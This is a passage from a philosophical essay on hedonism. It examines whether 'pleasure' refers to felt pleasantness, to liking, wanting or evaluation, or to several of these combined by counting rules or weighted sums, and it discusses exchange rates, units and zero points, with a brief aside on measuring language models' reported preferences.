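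Rawlette does try to show how the word gets its reference. She argues that people who had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant wouldn't understand what it meant for something to be intrinsically good. And if someone earnestly said that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that he meant something else by "pleasant". Even if she is right, this shows only that pleasure has to be among the things people call good. In an example from Carlsmith, Phoebe has refused in writing to enter a machine that would give her a more enjoyable but illusory life, and Allan drugs her and puts her in it. Wendell, a neighbour, thinks this is wrong because she said no, however much pleasure she gets. He may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem to have misunderstood the words he is using.

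We also can't tell by introspection which component of an ordinary pleasure is good, and Rawlette's own evidence shows the difficulty. Some people who take morphine, or who have had certain brain operations, say that they still feel their pain but that it no longer seems bad. Scientists infer that ordinary pain has at least two parts, a bodily sensation and a felt badness. People had been directly acquainted with pain for a very long time, but it took drugs and surgery to separate these parts. The felt badness might have parts of its own, such as dislike and an urge to make the pain stop, and introspection couldn't rule this out.

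Rawlette argues that felt badness is more than an urge to avoid something. She points out that people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborns feel pain although they can't plan to avoid it. These arguments are reasonable, but they rest on evidence about reflexes and babies rather than on acquaintance. She also relies on the finding that adrenaline doesn't change people's mood by itself, which is doubtful because unexplained arousal tended to feel bad in the 1979 experiments.

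The acquaintance argument is also hard to combine with the usual defence of felt-quality theories. Bramble answers the heterogeneity problem by citing Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that people make gross and lasting mistakes about their own current experience. If we can't reliably tell by introspection whether music and cold beer feel alike in some way, we probably can't use it to tell which part of an experience is good either.

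People who search their experience for what is good will find only things that they feel, just as a telephone survey will find only people who have telephones. Hedonists therefore can't use acquaintance to show that unfelt liking is worthless. They are better off arguing from cases such as the sleeping patients and Twin Bob, and admitting that these arguments rest on intuitions about value.

### Could "suffering" refer to a different component?

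"Suffering" might not need to refer to the opposite of whatever we choose for "pleasure". Carruthers thinks that largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence. Each word needs to name only what makes the relevant experiences good or bad, and what makes some experiences good might be a different kind of thing from what makes others bad.

The most promising reason for using different components is the urgency of suffering. Severe pain comes with an urge to make it stop, whereas many pleasures, such as lying in the sun, come with no urge to continue. So a hedonist might use "pleasure" for felt pleasantness and "suffering" for an urge to escape. The patients on morphine fit this proposal if they have lost the urge. So does an addict who is desperate for a drug that will give him no pleasure, because he may still be suffering.

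But we can also explain these cases by saying that pain and craving feel bad. The addict with the device on his wrist has urges without frustration, and he doesn't seem to be suffering. This suggests that craving is bad because of how it feels to go without, not because it is an urge. Pallies and Dietz also point out that a theorist who explains unpleasantness by something other than desire will face their dilemma again. If the urge to escape doesn't have to come with any feeling, someone could have a day that felt exactly like Amy's at the amusement park and be suffering throughout. The case for having "pleasure" and "suffering" refer to different kinds of thing is therefore weak, though a hedonist who takes them to refer to felt pleasantness and felt unpleasantness still can't assume that the two belong on one scale.

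Heathwood thinks he can explain why pleasure and pain are comparable. He holds that pleasure depends on desiring a sensation and pain on desiring *not* to have it. These desires are the same attitude with opposite contents, so their strengths should be comparable.

Pallies describes a case that raises a problem for this. Two violinists, Newbie and Diva, are playing at a party, and both would prefer the guests to listen. Newbie expects no attention and would be thrilled to get it. Diva takes attention for granted and would be devastated without it. If favouring something and being averse to its absence were one attitude, the violinists couldn't differ in this way, because they want an audience equally. So attraction and aversion seem to be different attitudes. Pallies's case concerns what is good for people, and the violinists' attitudes are toward an audience rather than their own sensations.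 But if attraction and aversion to sensations also differ, Heathwood can't get a common scale just by putting "not" in front of the thing desired.

Without a common scale, hedonists need an exchange rate. Let *P* be the total pleasure in a period, each minute's intensity added up, and let *S* be the total suffering, measured in its own units. The value of the period is then

*V* = *P* − *rS*,

where *r* is the number of units of pleasure needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Suppose a dinner party gives you an hour of pleasure at intensity 5, so *P* is 300, and half an hour of suffering at intensity 6 while your uncle talks, so *S* is 180. If *r* is 1, the evening is worth 120, and you should be glad you went. If *r* is 2, it is worth −60, and you should have stayed at home.

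One way to find *r* is to see what people choose. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others, who found that people can rate physical and mental pleasures and displeasures on a single scale, and that they tend to choose the options with the highest total. This is good evidence that people can weigh pleasure against displeasure. But they might not be choosing by the pleasantness they feel, and two people who rated the dinner party identically might still disagree about whether to go. More importantly, a hedonist thinks that an evening is worth choosing because of the pleasure and suffering in it. If she takes *r* from people's choices, she can't also use the total to show that those choices were right. A hedonist who believes that suffering matters more than pleasure can set *r* above 1, but she has to defend the number as a judgement about value, because she can't derive it from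 the meaning of "pleasure" or "suffering".

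## Counting several properties as pleasure

A hedonist who can't defend equating pleasure with any single component of valence might use "pleasure" for several of them. The hedonist could then require an experience to have any one of these components, all of them, or most of them to count as pleasure, just as a job advertisement can ask for either a degree or five years' experience, for both, or for most of the items on a list.

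### Disjunction, conjunction and cluster

Take four components: liking, wanting, evaluation and felt pleasantness. (Felt pleasantness replaces constructed feeling here, so that the rules don't exclude babies from the start.) Let *n* be the number of these that an episode has, from 0 to 4. All three rules then have the same form:

an episode is a pleasure if and only if *n* ≥ *k*.

The disjunction rule sets *k* to 1, so an episode with any one component counts as pleasure. The conjunction rule sets *k* to 4, so an episode needs all four components. A cluster rule sets *k* to 2 or 3. The same rules work for suffering if its components are dislike, an urge to get away, a representation of something as bad, and felt unpleasantness.

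As before, the drinker's extra liking for her drink is unfelt.

| Case | Components present | Disjunction (*k* = 1) | Cluster (*k* = 2) | Cluster (*k* = 3) | Conjunction (*k* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addict who gets no enjoyment | wanting | yes | no | no | no |
| Rat without dopamine, tasting sugar | liking, evaluation, perhaps feeling | yes | yes | only if the rat feels it | no |
| Drinker and the hidden smile | liking, wanting, evaluation | yes | yes | yes | no |
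| Confident parachutist | liking, evaluation, feeling, perhaps wanting | yes | yes | yes | only if she wants more |
| Terrified parachutist | none | no | no | no | no |

Under the disjunction rule, wanting alone is enough for pleasure, so an addict has a pleasure every time his urge returns. If all pleasures are good, a dealer does his customers some good by keeping them addicted. Removing wanting from the list avoids this result, but a state would still count as a pleasure if it involved either liking or felt pleasantness. Because liking can be unfelt, a hospital could still improve its sleeping patients' nights by running sugar into their stomachs. If that was a good reason not to use "pleasure" for liking alone, it is an equally good reason to leave unfelt liking off the list. A hedonist who adopts a disjunction has to defend the value of each property without the others, which is more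 than a hedonist who picks a single component has to defend.

The conjunction rule excludes dubious pleasures, but also some obvious ones. Someone who sits by the fire after a good dinner, wanting nothing, may like her situation, see it as good and feel wonderful. She has only three of the components, so under this rule she has no pleasure. Nor does the rat, even if the sugar tastes as good to it as it would to a child. The result for suffering is worse, because the rule implies that a patient too exhausted to feel any urge to escape his pain is not suffering.

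The closest view to conjunction in the philosophical literature is a hybrid theory, on which a pleasure needs both a felt quality and an attitude. In *An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies lists three problems for felt-quality theories, such as the possibility of a person who is indifferent to the feeling, and three for attitudinal theories, such as the Euthyphro problem. He hopes that combining the two can avoid most of these problems. His own version requires only that the experience dispose the person to desire it. The woman by the fire could meet that condition, since she would presumably want the feeling to continue if somebody threatened to interrupt it. But an argument for combining a feeling with an attitude to that feeling doesn't support also requiring the neuroscientists' kind of wanting.

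Cluster rules allow some of the properties to be missing. Richard Boyd used clusters to explain kinds such as biological species, whose members share many properties although an individual can lack some of them. A tiger can be born white or lose a leg and still be a tiger. Boyd doesn't have to say how many tiger properties are enough, because causes such as common descent keep the properties together, and biologists can accept that some animals are borderline cases. A hedonist can't do this so easily, because she has to say whether anything good happened to the drinker. Experiments can show how often the components occur together, but not that three are enough to make an episode good and two are not.

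The answers also depend on how we count the components. If Carruthers is right that liking something just is representing it as good, liking and evaluation are one component, and there are only three. Suppose the rat feels nothing and *k* is 2. Then it has a pleasure only if liking and evaluation are two components. The dispute over whether they are one or two may be partly about how to describe the same brain process, and it would be strange if the rat's welfare depended on that.

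The table shows a further problem. Many people will think that the rat has a pleasure if it feels the sweetness, and that the drinker, who feels nothing, has none. No value of *k* gives both answers, because excluding the drinker means setting *k* at 4, which also excludes the rat. A hedonist can fix this by also requiring that an episode include the feeling. But then she should ask what the other components are for, since the feeling now decides all the difficult cases.

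### Several hedonic tones

Some philosophers had concluded, without relying on neuroscience, that pleasure is several things. In his chapter *The Hedonic Good*, G. H. von Wright warns that "pleasure" covers very different things, and that having one word for them can make them look alike. Goldstein (1985), in *Hedonic pluralism*, defined the pluralist position as the thesis that "pleasure" has no single, all-embracing definition. He was not a pluralist himself, and he criticised the reasoning behind the thesis and suggested some single definitions that he thought escaped the usual objections.

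Massin, who adopts Goldstein's term, points out that pluralism comes in degrees. An extreme pluralist thinks no two pleasures share an essential property. A moderate pluralist thinks pleasures fall into groups whose members have something important in common. Either way, a pluralist definition of "pleasure" is a string of definitions joined by "or".

Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, argues that the felt-quality approach could survive even if pleasures have no common feel, though philosophers generally assume otherwise. In that case, he says, we should conclude that there are several hedonic tones. The pleasure of a hot bath might have one and the pleasure of solving a problem another, and different kinds of suffering might also have different tones. The pleasant tones would all be good in themselves, whether or not anybody prefers them. Labukt doesn't think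 felt-quality theorists are forced into this pluralism, because in his view neither introspection nor science has clearly shown that pleasures lack a common feel. He also finds attempts to explain pleasure by liking or wanting implausible.

That last condition is essential to the theory. Someone who believes in a single hedonic tone can pick out pleasures by the tone and then say that a pleasure is good only if the person wants it. Labukt can't say this, because goodness is the only thing that distinguishes the pleasant tones from other feelings. So he has to accept that a person with no interest in a pleasant feeling is still better off for having it, which Sobel found so odd with chocolate ice cream.

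Labukt makes the theory more flexible in two ways. Some tones might be aspects of other experiences, as loudness is an aspect of a sound, while others exist more independently, as a good mood perhaps does. Many pleasures also probably contain more than one tone. An evening at the opera with an old friend might mix the tones of music, company and wine. Such mixing would partly explain why people find the tones hard to identify by introspection, but like Bramble's tiny scattered feelings, it also makes the theory harder to check.

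A sceptic might say that no feeling is good or bad in itself, and that evolution has given us the illusion that some are. The philosopher Sharon Street has suggested an evolutionary explanation of this kind. Labukt accepts that such an illusion could spread once it existed, because creatures that avoided pain would leave more offspring, but he thinks the explanation leaves out how the illusion works. If the feel of a severe toothache is neutral, we still need to know why it seems so overwhelmingly bad. He compares the evolutionary answer to explaining how time travel works by saying that time travellers have more children. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a toothache is the most favourable example he could have chosen. A mild pleasure, such as hearing leaves rustle, doesn't seem overwhelmingly good.

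### Variety among pleasures

Pluralism also gives a hedonist a possible answer to an old objection. Compare eighty years of enjoying a warm bath with eighty years that contain the same amount of enjoyment from friends, work, food and music. If there is only one kind of pleasure and nothing else matters, the two lives are equally good, which is hard to believe. If there are several irreducibly different pleasures, a hedonist can say that variety, or some balance among them, is good in itself. Labukt reports that T. L. S. Sprigge emphasized this point in defending pluralism. Labukt himself says that pluralism doesn't imply that variety is good, and that the claim may be hard to justify.

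Variety is a feature of a whole life, not a pleasure felt at a particular moment, so a hedonist who counts it as a basic good gives up the claim that only pleasures are good. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, mentions variety and improvement over time among the features of whole lives that some philosophers count as basic goods.

Regret over a missed pleasure is weak evidence for pluralism about value, the view that things can be good in different ways. If you choose a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, it would be silly to regret missing the medium one, because the large one contains everything that was good about it. But if you spend the day on the beach and miss a philosophy discussion, you may reasonably feel that you lost something, even if the beach was the better choice. Some philosophers infer that each good thing has its own kind of value. Heathwood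 thinks a hedonist can explain the regret without that claim. The pleasures of the beach and of philosophy are very unlike each other, and you can regret missing a different good thing even if both are good in the same way.

Franz Brentano's mockery of hedonic arithmetic is harder to dismiss. He thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times in intensity, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. If pleasure includes several tones with no common scale, nobody can work out how many times more intense the cigar's pleasure would have to be.

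### From tones to components

Counting several tones as pleasure seems a reasonable answer to variety splitting. If the pleasures of music and of quenching a thirst share no quality, "pleasure" can still refer to both. But liking, wanting, evaluation and felt pleasantness differ from each other much more than two tones do.

Massin thinks that pleasantness could vary in quality as well as intensity and still be one property. Red and green are different, but both are colours, and nothing can be red and green all over at once. The pleasantness of music and the pleasantness of cold water might be related in the same way. He suggests that if one mental act can be pleasant in one sense and unpleasant in another, this is a sign that pleasantness has split into unrelated properties. He adapts this sign from Max Scheler and offers it only as a symptom, because saying that two properties exclude each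 other already assumes that they belong to the same family.

The components show this symptom, since they can be positive and negative toward the same thing. Someone eating a bag of stale crisps can feel drawn to the next one while disliking the one in his mouth, so his attitude to the crisps is positive in one sense and negative in another. An addict can likewise be attracted to an injection he finds disgusting. If Massin's test is a good one, splitting pleasure into components divides it more thoroughly than any difference between the pleasures of music and water does.

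The evidence that each item is good also differs between the two cases. People have enjoyed music without being thirsty and quenched a thirst without hearing music, and are confident that both were worth having. So a pluralist about tones can use experience to defend each item. Nobody has comparable experience of unfelt liking. We know of it from thought experiments and laboratory reports, and the conviction that pleasure is good comes from cases where liking and feeling occurred together. Labukt's theory doesn't help here, because everything on his list is a way of feeling, and unfelt liking doesn't feel like anything.

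### Is it still hedonism?

If someone uses "pleasure" for several properties because each is good, an opponent may object that she has replaced hedonism with a list of goods.

The complaint assumes that goodness is all the items have in common. This is nearly true of the tones, though they are also all feelings. It is less true of the components, which also tend to occur together. But occurring together can't be what makes them good, because a faster heartbeat also accompanies many pleasures, and nobody thinks the heartbeat is good in itself.

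The opponent then says that if goodness is all that unites pleasures, "pleasure is good" explains nothing. That is right, but claims about particular pleasures can still explain something. Vitamins, for example, have no chemical structure in common. They are organic substances that people need in small amounts, so "people need vitamins" is true by definition and explains nothing. But "people need vitamin C because the body uses it to make collagen" explains a good deal. Similarly, a pluralist can say that a particular tone is good because of how it feels. For someone who counts only feelings as pleasures, "only pleasures are good" is not trivial either, because it means that nothing except a feeling is good, which many people deny.

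Some strange things count as pleasures under this definition. A widow may think her grief is good in itself, though it hurts, because feeling nothing would be worse. If a pleasure is any feeling that is good in itself, and she is right about her grief, then her grief is a pleasure. Massin also defines pleasure by its goodness, but requires that the episode be good for the person who has it. This excludes her grief if it is good only as a tribute to her husband. But she may think it is good for her too, and she would still be astonished to hear it called a pleasure.

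The last step of the argument is that a theory with several independent explanations of goodness is a list theory, not hedonism. The pluralist can accept most of the argument and deny that it counts against her view. Heathwood distinguishes which things are good from what makes them good. On a list theory, each item typically makes itself good, so the items need no common explanation. If health is on the list, being healthy is good simply because it is being healthy. A hedonist who thinks pleasure is a single property also has to stop explaining somewhere. She stops at "because it is pleasant", and the pluralist stops at several properties instead of one.

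Heathwood's distinction also shows who counts as a pluralist about value. Enjoying coffee and enjoying finishing a logic proof are different kinds of pleasure, but a traditional hedonist isn't a pluralist, because she explains the goodness of both by saying that they are pleasures. The fact that the coffee pleasure is a pleasure of taste plays no part in her explanation. Someone who values both pleasure and knowledge can't become a monist by grouping them into the single kind "pleasure or knowledge", since her enjoyment of coffee is good because it is a pleasure, not because it belongs to that combined kind.

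The disjunction rule therefore makes a hedonist a pluralist about value, since the drinker's unfelt liking would be good because it is liking, not because it is "liking or feeling". The conjunction rule lets her remain a monist, since one combination makes every pleasure good. A cluster rule is awkward because it gives the same explanation every time, that the experience had three of the four properties, but this doesn't sound like a reason the experience was worth having.

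Labukt's theory is monistic in one respect and pluralistic in another. All pleasures share goodness, which Massin would count as a single real property if goodness is a real property. But each tone is good because of its own feel, so there are several explanations of why pleasures are good. Pummer (2017) classes hedonism as the monistic view that only pleasure is good for individuals non-derivatively, meaning not because of some other good. A pluralist about tones can accept this view, though she isn't a monist by Heathwood's test.

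I don't think it matters much whether we call her a hedonist. It matters more that she can no longer use a main argument for hedonism, which is that every explanation of why something is good ends in pleasure. Her explanations end in several properties, and she has to explain why there are no others.

### What keeps the list closed?

People also need small amounts of iron, which isn't a vitamin because it is a mineral. Only organic substances count as vitamins by convention, and a doctor who told patients that vitamins were the only such nutrients they needed would be making a serious mistake. The pluralist hedonist has to show that leaving knowledge, beauty and friendship off her list isn't the same kind of mistake.

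Every kind of pluralist faces a version of this problem. Heathwood imagines a list of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. We can ask why it includes those five and not virtue or self-respect. If nothing explains the choice, the list looks arbitrary. If some feature explains it, that feature seems to be what makes all five good, and the pluralist has become a monist. The pluralist can reply that if there are several basic goods, nobody should expect a further explanation. She can also ask the monist why there is only one good, which may be just as hard to answer.

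This defence works better for someone with a long list than for a pluralist hedonist. We usually put an item on a list because it seems good when we consider it separately. W. D. Ross, for example, compared two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other of vicious ones. Most people think the virtuous universe is better, so Ross concluded that virtue is good in itself. A hedonist who adds unfelt liking to her list because it seems good has no obvious reason to leave out virtue, which seems good to far more people.

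She could say that people value knowledge and virtue for their own sake only because both reliably bring pleasure. Heathwood warns that explanations like this risk discrediting all our intuitions about value. They are especially dangerous for a pluralist about components, because if unfelt liking seems good to anyone, the most likely explanation is that liking is nearly always felt.

Or she could say that nothing can make a life better for someone without affecting how it feels to live it. This is a principled reason to exclude knowledge, since someone who is deceived can feel exactly as they would if their beliefs were true. It would also exclude beauty that nobody experiences. Other things could still be added to the list, because a feeling of awe, or the look of a deep blue, might be good without being pleasant. But the principle excludes most of what hedonists have wanted to exclude.

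A pluralist about tones can accept this principle without dropping anything from her list, because everything on it is a feeling. A pluralist about components would have to drop the drinker's unfelt liking and the neuroscientists' wanting, which the principle excludes for the same reason that it excludes undetected deception. Only felt pleasantness, in however many tones, would stay on her list.

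## Adding the components with weights

The rules for counting components ignore how strong each one is. Someone who faintly enjoys a biscuit and someone who adores it both have liking, so both get one point for it. A hedonist could instead score the strength of each component, give more weight to the ones that matter more, and add up the results, as a university might combine marks for an exam, an essay and a practical into one grade. Leaving out the constructed component for simplicity, she would say that

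value = *wL*·*L* + *wW*·*W* + *wE*·*E*,

where *L*, *W* and *E* are an experience's scores for liking, wanting and evaluation, and *wL*, *wW* and *wE* are the weights. Choosing a single component is a special case. If *wL* is 1 and the other weights are 0, value is just liking.

Suppose a man can spend an hour listening to a favourite record (X) or watching a television series that he finds hard to switch off (Y). X scores 8 for liking, 2 for wanting and 5 for evaluation. Y scores 3, 9 and 6.

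| Weights for liking, wanting and evaluation | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| one third each | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, with every wanting score tripled | 7.0 | 8.4 |

The second set of weights unsurprisingly reverses the first result, because someone who thinks liking matters most should prefer the record. The last row is more worrying because Y comes out ahead again, even though the weights and the man's evening are the same as in the row above. The only change is that wanting is recorded in units a third of the size, so that 2 becomes 6 and 9 becomes 27, like switching from yards to feet.

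So "liking matters three times as much as wanting" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much wanting counts as one unit. If a driver says that minutes matter twice as much as money, we can't tell which route he should take unless we know whether he counts in pounds or pence. We can offset a change of unit by changing the weight, and dividing *wW* by 3 here brings back 6.2 and 4.8. But that helps only if there was a reason to pair the original weight with the original unit.

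If every scale runs from 0 to 10, with 10 for the strongest wanting or liking anyone has ever had, the value of one experience can change because of an unrelated one. For example, if a new drug caused cravings twice as strong as any before, a peach that used to score 3 for wanting would score 1.5, and its value would fall although nothing about eating a peach had changed.

### Where weights could come from

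One option is to weight the components by how strongly people feel them. According to *Back to Kahneman*, Bentham defined a person's total pleasure as the number of "just noticeable" increments of happiness, each lasting a minimum time. We could similarly define one unit of liking, and one unit of wanting, as the smallest difference a person can notice.

Counting noticeable differences would give the components a common unit, but people who notice more don't necessarily enjoy more. A wine taster might be able to tell apart twenty levels of enjoyment between a neutral glass and her favourite, while her husband can tell apart five. She would get four times as many units from the favourite as he does, even if they were equally delighted. The method also gives unfelt liking no weight, because nobody notices it, and gives a craving a lot of weight, because it is so noticeable. If we count only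 noticeable differences in how *pleasant* something feels, we are back to measuring felt pleasantness alone.

Researchers could also ask people how pleasant various experiences were overall, score each experience for liking, wanting and evaluation, and find the weights that best predict the answers. This depends on the answers meaning roughly the same thing from one person to the next. *The comparability of subjective scales* defends that assumption by arguing that people want to be understood, so they use a scale as they expect others to use it, which makes their answers comparable, or close enough. Even if that's right, it shows only that one person's 6 for pleasantness is about the same as another's, not how many points of wanting equal one point of liking.

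Overall ratings also have faults. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a study in which patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied a lot. Patients' later ratings of the whole procedure correlated well (0.67) with the average of their discomfort at its worst and in the last few moments, and hardly at all (0.03) with the procedure's length. Weights that predicted those ratings would imply that the length of a painful procedure makes almost no difference.

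A deeper problem is that if overall ratings are good enough to check the weights against, they already measure pleasure. The weighted sum would then be a way of predicting those ratings. That wouldn't show that pleasure consists of the components, just as estimating a patient's weight from his height and waist doesn't show that weight consists of them.

Trade-offs look more promising because they fix the weights and the units together. Suppose the man with the record is indifferent between X and an evening that scores 7 for liking, 5 for wanting and 5 for evaluation. One point of liking is then worth three points of wanting to him, so *wL* must be three times *wW*. If we triple the wanting scores, he will need nine points of wanting to make up for the lost point of liking, and *wW* will fall to a third of what it was.

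But trade-offs show what people prefer, and people don't always prefer what is most pleasant. Kahneman and his co-authors call the weight an outcome has in someone's choices its decision utility, and its hedonic quality its experienced utility. They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him a shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between the toasters. If we took our weights from his choices, we would conclude that the shock made no difference to him.

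People whose memory works normally make similar mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the two trials, 69% chose the longer one. The longer trial added half a minute of pain to the shorter one, so if their choices measured pleasure and suffering, the extra pain would have to be good, but everyone had taken their hand out as soon as they could.

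These people were choosing from memory, so one could reasonably reply that we should look at better-informed choices. People who compare descriptions of a longer and a shorter trial side by side almost always choose the shorter. But even well-informed people choose things for reasons other than pleasure. A woman may choose to sit through a dull school concert because her son is in it, even if she's offered a more enjoyable evening. Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has already established that experienced utility is the thing to measure.

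Inferring the weights from a person's choices is also circular if one of the components is wanting, because wanting influences the choices we would use to decide how much it matters. An addict's wanting strongly influences his choices, so it will get an enormous weight, and an injection he doesn't enjoy will come out as one of the best things in his day.

We could weight each component by its effect on the brain's "common currency", without asking people anything. This would give liking, wanting and evaluation a shared unit, but the currency may track choice rather than pleasantness, as with the foul-tasting medicine. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, suggests that a system might even represent value in this way without its states being pleasant or unpleasant.

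Williams writes about language models, the programs behind chatbots. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, gave models pairs of transcripts, presented as conversations they had just had, and asked which had made them happier. The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to assign each conversation a number, with a zero point separating good experiences from bad. So a system that may feel nothing can still yield a single scale with a zero point. Williams replies that the numbers could reflect preferences or beliefs about feelings rather than anything like pleasure. Across 42 models, the numbers correlated only moderately (0.47) with the models' ratings of each conversation on a scale from 1 to 7.

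### Is there an amount of pleasure to measure?

These difficulties might just mean that pleasure is hard to measure. But ordinary experiences may not contain any single amount of pleasure, in which case no method of finding weights could measure one.

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) proposes working out how happy someone has been over a period from a dense record of how good or bad each moment was. The value of an episode is the sum of these momentary values, and the person's objective happiness is the average of those values. The economist Francis Edgeworth had imagined something similar in 1881, a machine that would trace the height of a person's pleasure on a moving surface, so that the area under the curve gave the quantity of happiness.

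Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin showed that surprisingly little is needed to justify the sum. Suppose that a neutral period never changes the value of the whole, that making any moment better never makes the whole worse, and that replacing one part with a better part always makes the whole better. If *u*(*t*) is the person's rating at time *t*, it follows that episodes rank in the order of

∫ *v*(*u*(*t*)) d*t*,

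where *v* converts ratings into amounts, and a neutral rating converts to 0. The ratings only have to put moments in the right order and identify the neutral point. Duration then provides the unit. If ten minutes at a rating of 5 are exactly as good as twenty minutes at a rating of 3, then *v*(5) is twice *v*(3), whatever numbers people happened to use.

This method could help a hedonist weight intensity against duration, but not liking against wanting. It requires each moment to already have a place in a single order from bad to good. A moment that scores 8, 2 and 5 on three separate scales has no such place until somebody chooses the weights.

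Andrew Alwood's objection would apply even if we set wanting and evaluation aside. *How Pleasures Make Life Better* (Alwood 2017) reaches a conclusion like Labukt's, that felt-quality theorists who admit that pleasures feel quite different must recognise several kinds of pleasure, each good in its own right. Alwood (2018) argues that joy and tranquillity each come in amounts, but no further quality makes both of them pleasant, so a single scale of pleasantness has nothing to measure. We can speak of the intensity of someone's joy, but speaking of the intensity of their tranquillity is a stretch, because becoming more tranquil doesn't usually make an experience more intense. On Alwood's view, pleasure itself has no intensity. Describing a moment with a joy of 4 and a tranquillity of 7 would take both numbers, whereas Kahneman wants to use one.

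The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö thinks that people can tell how good they feel by attending to their experience as a whole. Alwood answers that they may be picking out whichever feeling is most conspicuous. A mother at her daughter's wedding might say she feels wonderful because she notices her joy and overlooks how little tranquillity she has. It's hard to see how introspection could show which of them is right.

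Moen offers a different reply by proposing a single hedonic dimension, since any dimension allows for more and less. In one of his examples, the first four slices of bread are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and anything past the seventh is painful. It seems natural to describe this as moving along a single line, and nobody has to learn a rule to do it. If he is right, joy and tranquillity can have a common measure, as Kagan's different sounds do, so Kahneman can describe each moment with one number.

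The bread example shows that we can order the slices by how pleasant they are, but not that the first slice is twice as pleasant as the third. To show that, we would need something like the argument from duration. Bread is also an easy case, because the same kind of experience gradually changes from pleasant to unpleasant. Alwood can accept that each kind of pleasure has its own scale and still deny that we can place joy and tranquillity on the same one.

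Both views should worry a hedonist who wants to keep the weighted sum. If Alwood is right, the sum can't measure an amount of pleasure, because there is no such amount. If Moen is right, the amount of pleasure is the hedonic tone of the experience. Liking and evaluation might cause or accompany that tone, and we could use them to estimate it, but we wouldn't need to add them up to say what pleasure is.

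A hedonist could still say that the weights express how much each component is *worth*. This view is coherent, but she then has to explain how these values relate and how we can compare them, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes for anyone who believes in several basic values. She can't answer that she has measured the pleasure and found more of it in X.

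### Where does a component turn bad?

So far every score has been positive. To account for suffering, a hedonist has to find the zero on each scale, the point below which a component counts against an experience.

Changing the zero on a scale doesn't affect which of two equally long experiences is better, since it changes the value of both by the same amount. If they differ in length, it can change which is better. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, three hours of X are worth 18.6 and five hours of Y are worth 24.0, so Y is better. If the neutral point for liking is actually 5, X's liking is +3 and Y's is −2, and each hour is worth 3 less. Three hours of X are then worth 9.6 and five hours of Y are worth 9.0, so X is better.

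Liking probably has a natural zero. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and distress to heat and cold, which they regard as distinct attributes with separate scales that meet at a neutral point. If you put one hand in warm water and the other in separate, slightly warmer water, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral has changed, but the neutral feeling is the same. They think the neutral hedonic state is similarly constant, and distinctive enough to compare across occasions and even between people.

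Even with a common zero, a hedonist needs an exchange rate between pleasure and suffering. A common zero also doesn't show that things that produce good feelings can cancel the effects of things that produce bad ones. Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz leave that question open in the *Preface* to a 1999 book on hedonic psychology.

The zeros for wanting and evaluation are harder to interpret. Wanting has an obvious zero, the point where something neither attracts nor repels. The rats that found the salty lever repulsive were below zero, and they rose above it after they became short of sodium. But that zero separates approach from avoidance, not good from bad. Someone resting in a warm bath may want nothing and be no worse off, while a strong, unsatisfied craving usually feels bad. If craving is bad, *wW* should be negative for cravings, though it might be positive for a healthy appetite before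 dinner.

Evaluation has a zero point if the brain represents some things as good and others as bad. But researchers can't find it from pairwise choices, because adding 10 to the value of every option leaves all the choices the same. They could look for the point at which someone is indifferent between continuing an experience and stopping it, but that point depends on what would happen after stopping. A bored man on a train would rather continue his journey than get off at a deserted station in the rain, even if he isn't enjoying himself.

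*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale (2026)* proposes that feeling good is registering, through one's internal signals, that one is moving away from a set of states that roughly amounts to death, and that feeling bad is registering movement towards it. The faster the movement, the stronger the feeling. This would settle both the zero and the unit of valence, since zero would be standing still and the unit would be a unit of speed. The hypothesis is very speculative, and it would have to explain why a dying person can enjoy a joke. But if it were true, valence would be a single quantity, and a hedonist would have a reason to drop the weights.

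### Add or multiply?

Adding the components assumes that an extra point of wanting adds the same value however much liking there is, which seems false. Eagerness for the next bite may make eating a peach better, but an addict who gets no enjoyment from a drug can also be eager for it, and his eagerness doesn't make his experience any better. If he scores 0 for liking, 10 for wanting and 0 for evaluation, equal weights give his craving a value of 3.3, which is higher than the value of an experience that scores 3 on every component.

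If we multiply the scores instead, the addict's product is 0 however strong the craving is, because one of the other scores is 0. Multiplying is a graded version of the conjunction rule, just as adding is a graded version of the disjunction rule, and it has the same problem with the rat that has no dopamine. The rat's wanting is about 0, so the product is about 0 no matter how good the sugar tastes to the rat.

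Multiplying has the advantage that no change of units can affect the order. X's scores multiply to 80 and Y's to 162. Tripling the scores for wanting gives 240 and 486, so Y is still ahead by the same ratio. To give a component more weight, we would raise its score to a higher power, and the order would still not depend on the units.

But multiplying makes the zero points matter much more. If the true zero for liking were 2 points higher, X's scores would be 6, 2 and 5, which multiply to 60, and Y's would be 1, 9 and 6, which multiply to 54. This reverses their order even though they last equally long. Negative scores cause a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number. A pinch that scores −4 for liking and −5 for wanting would get +20 from those two components, so being disliked and being repellent would together make it good. A hedonist could avoid this by multiplying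 only positive scores and treating suffering separately, but then she would need another rule for experiences that are partly pleasant and partly not.

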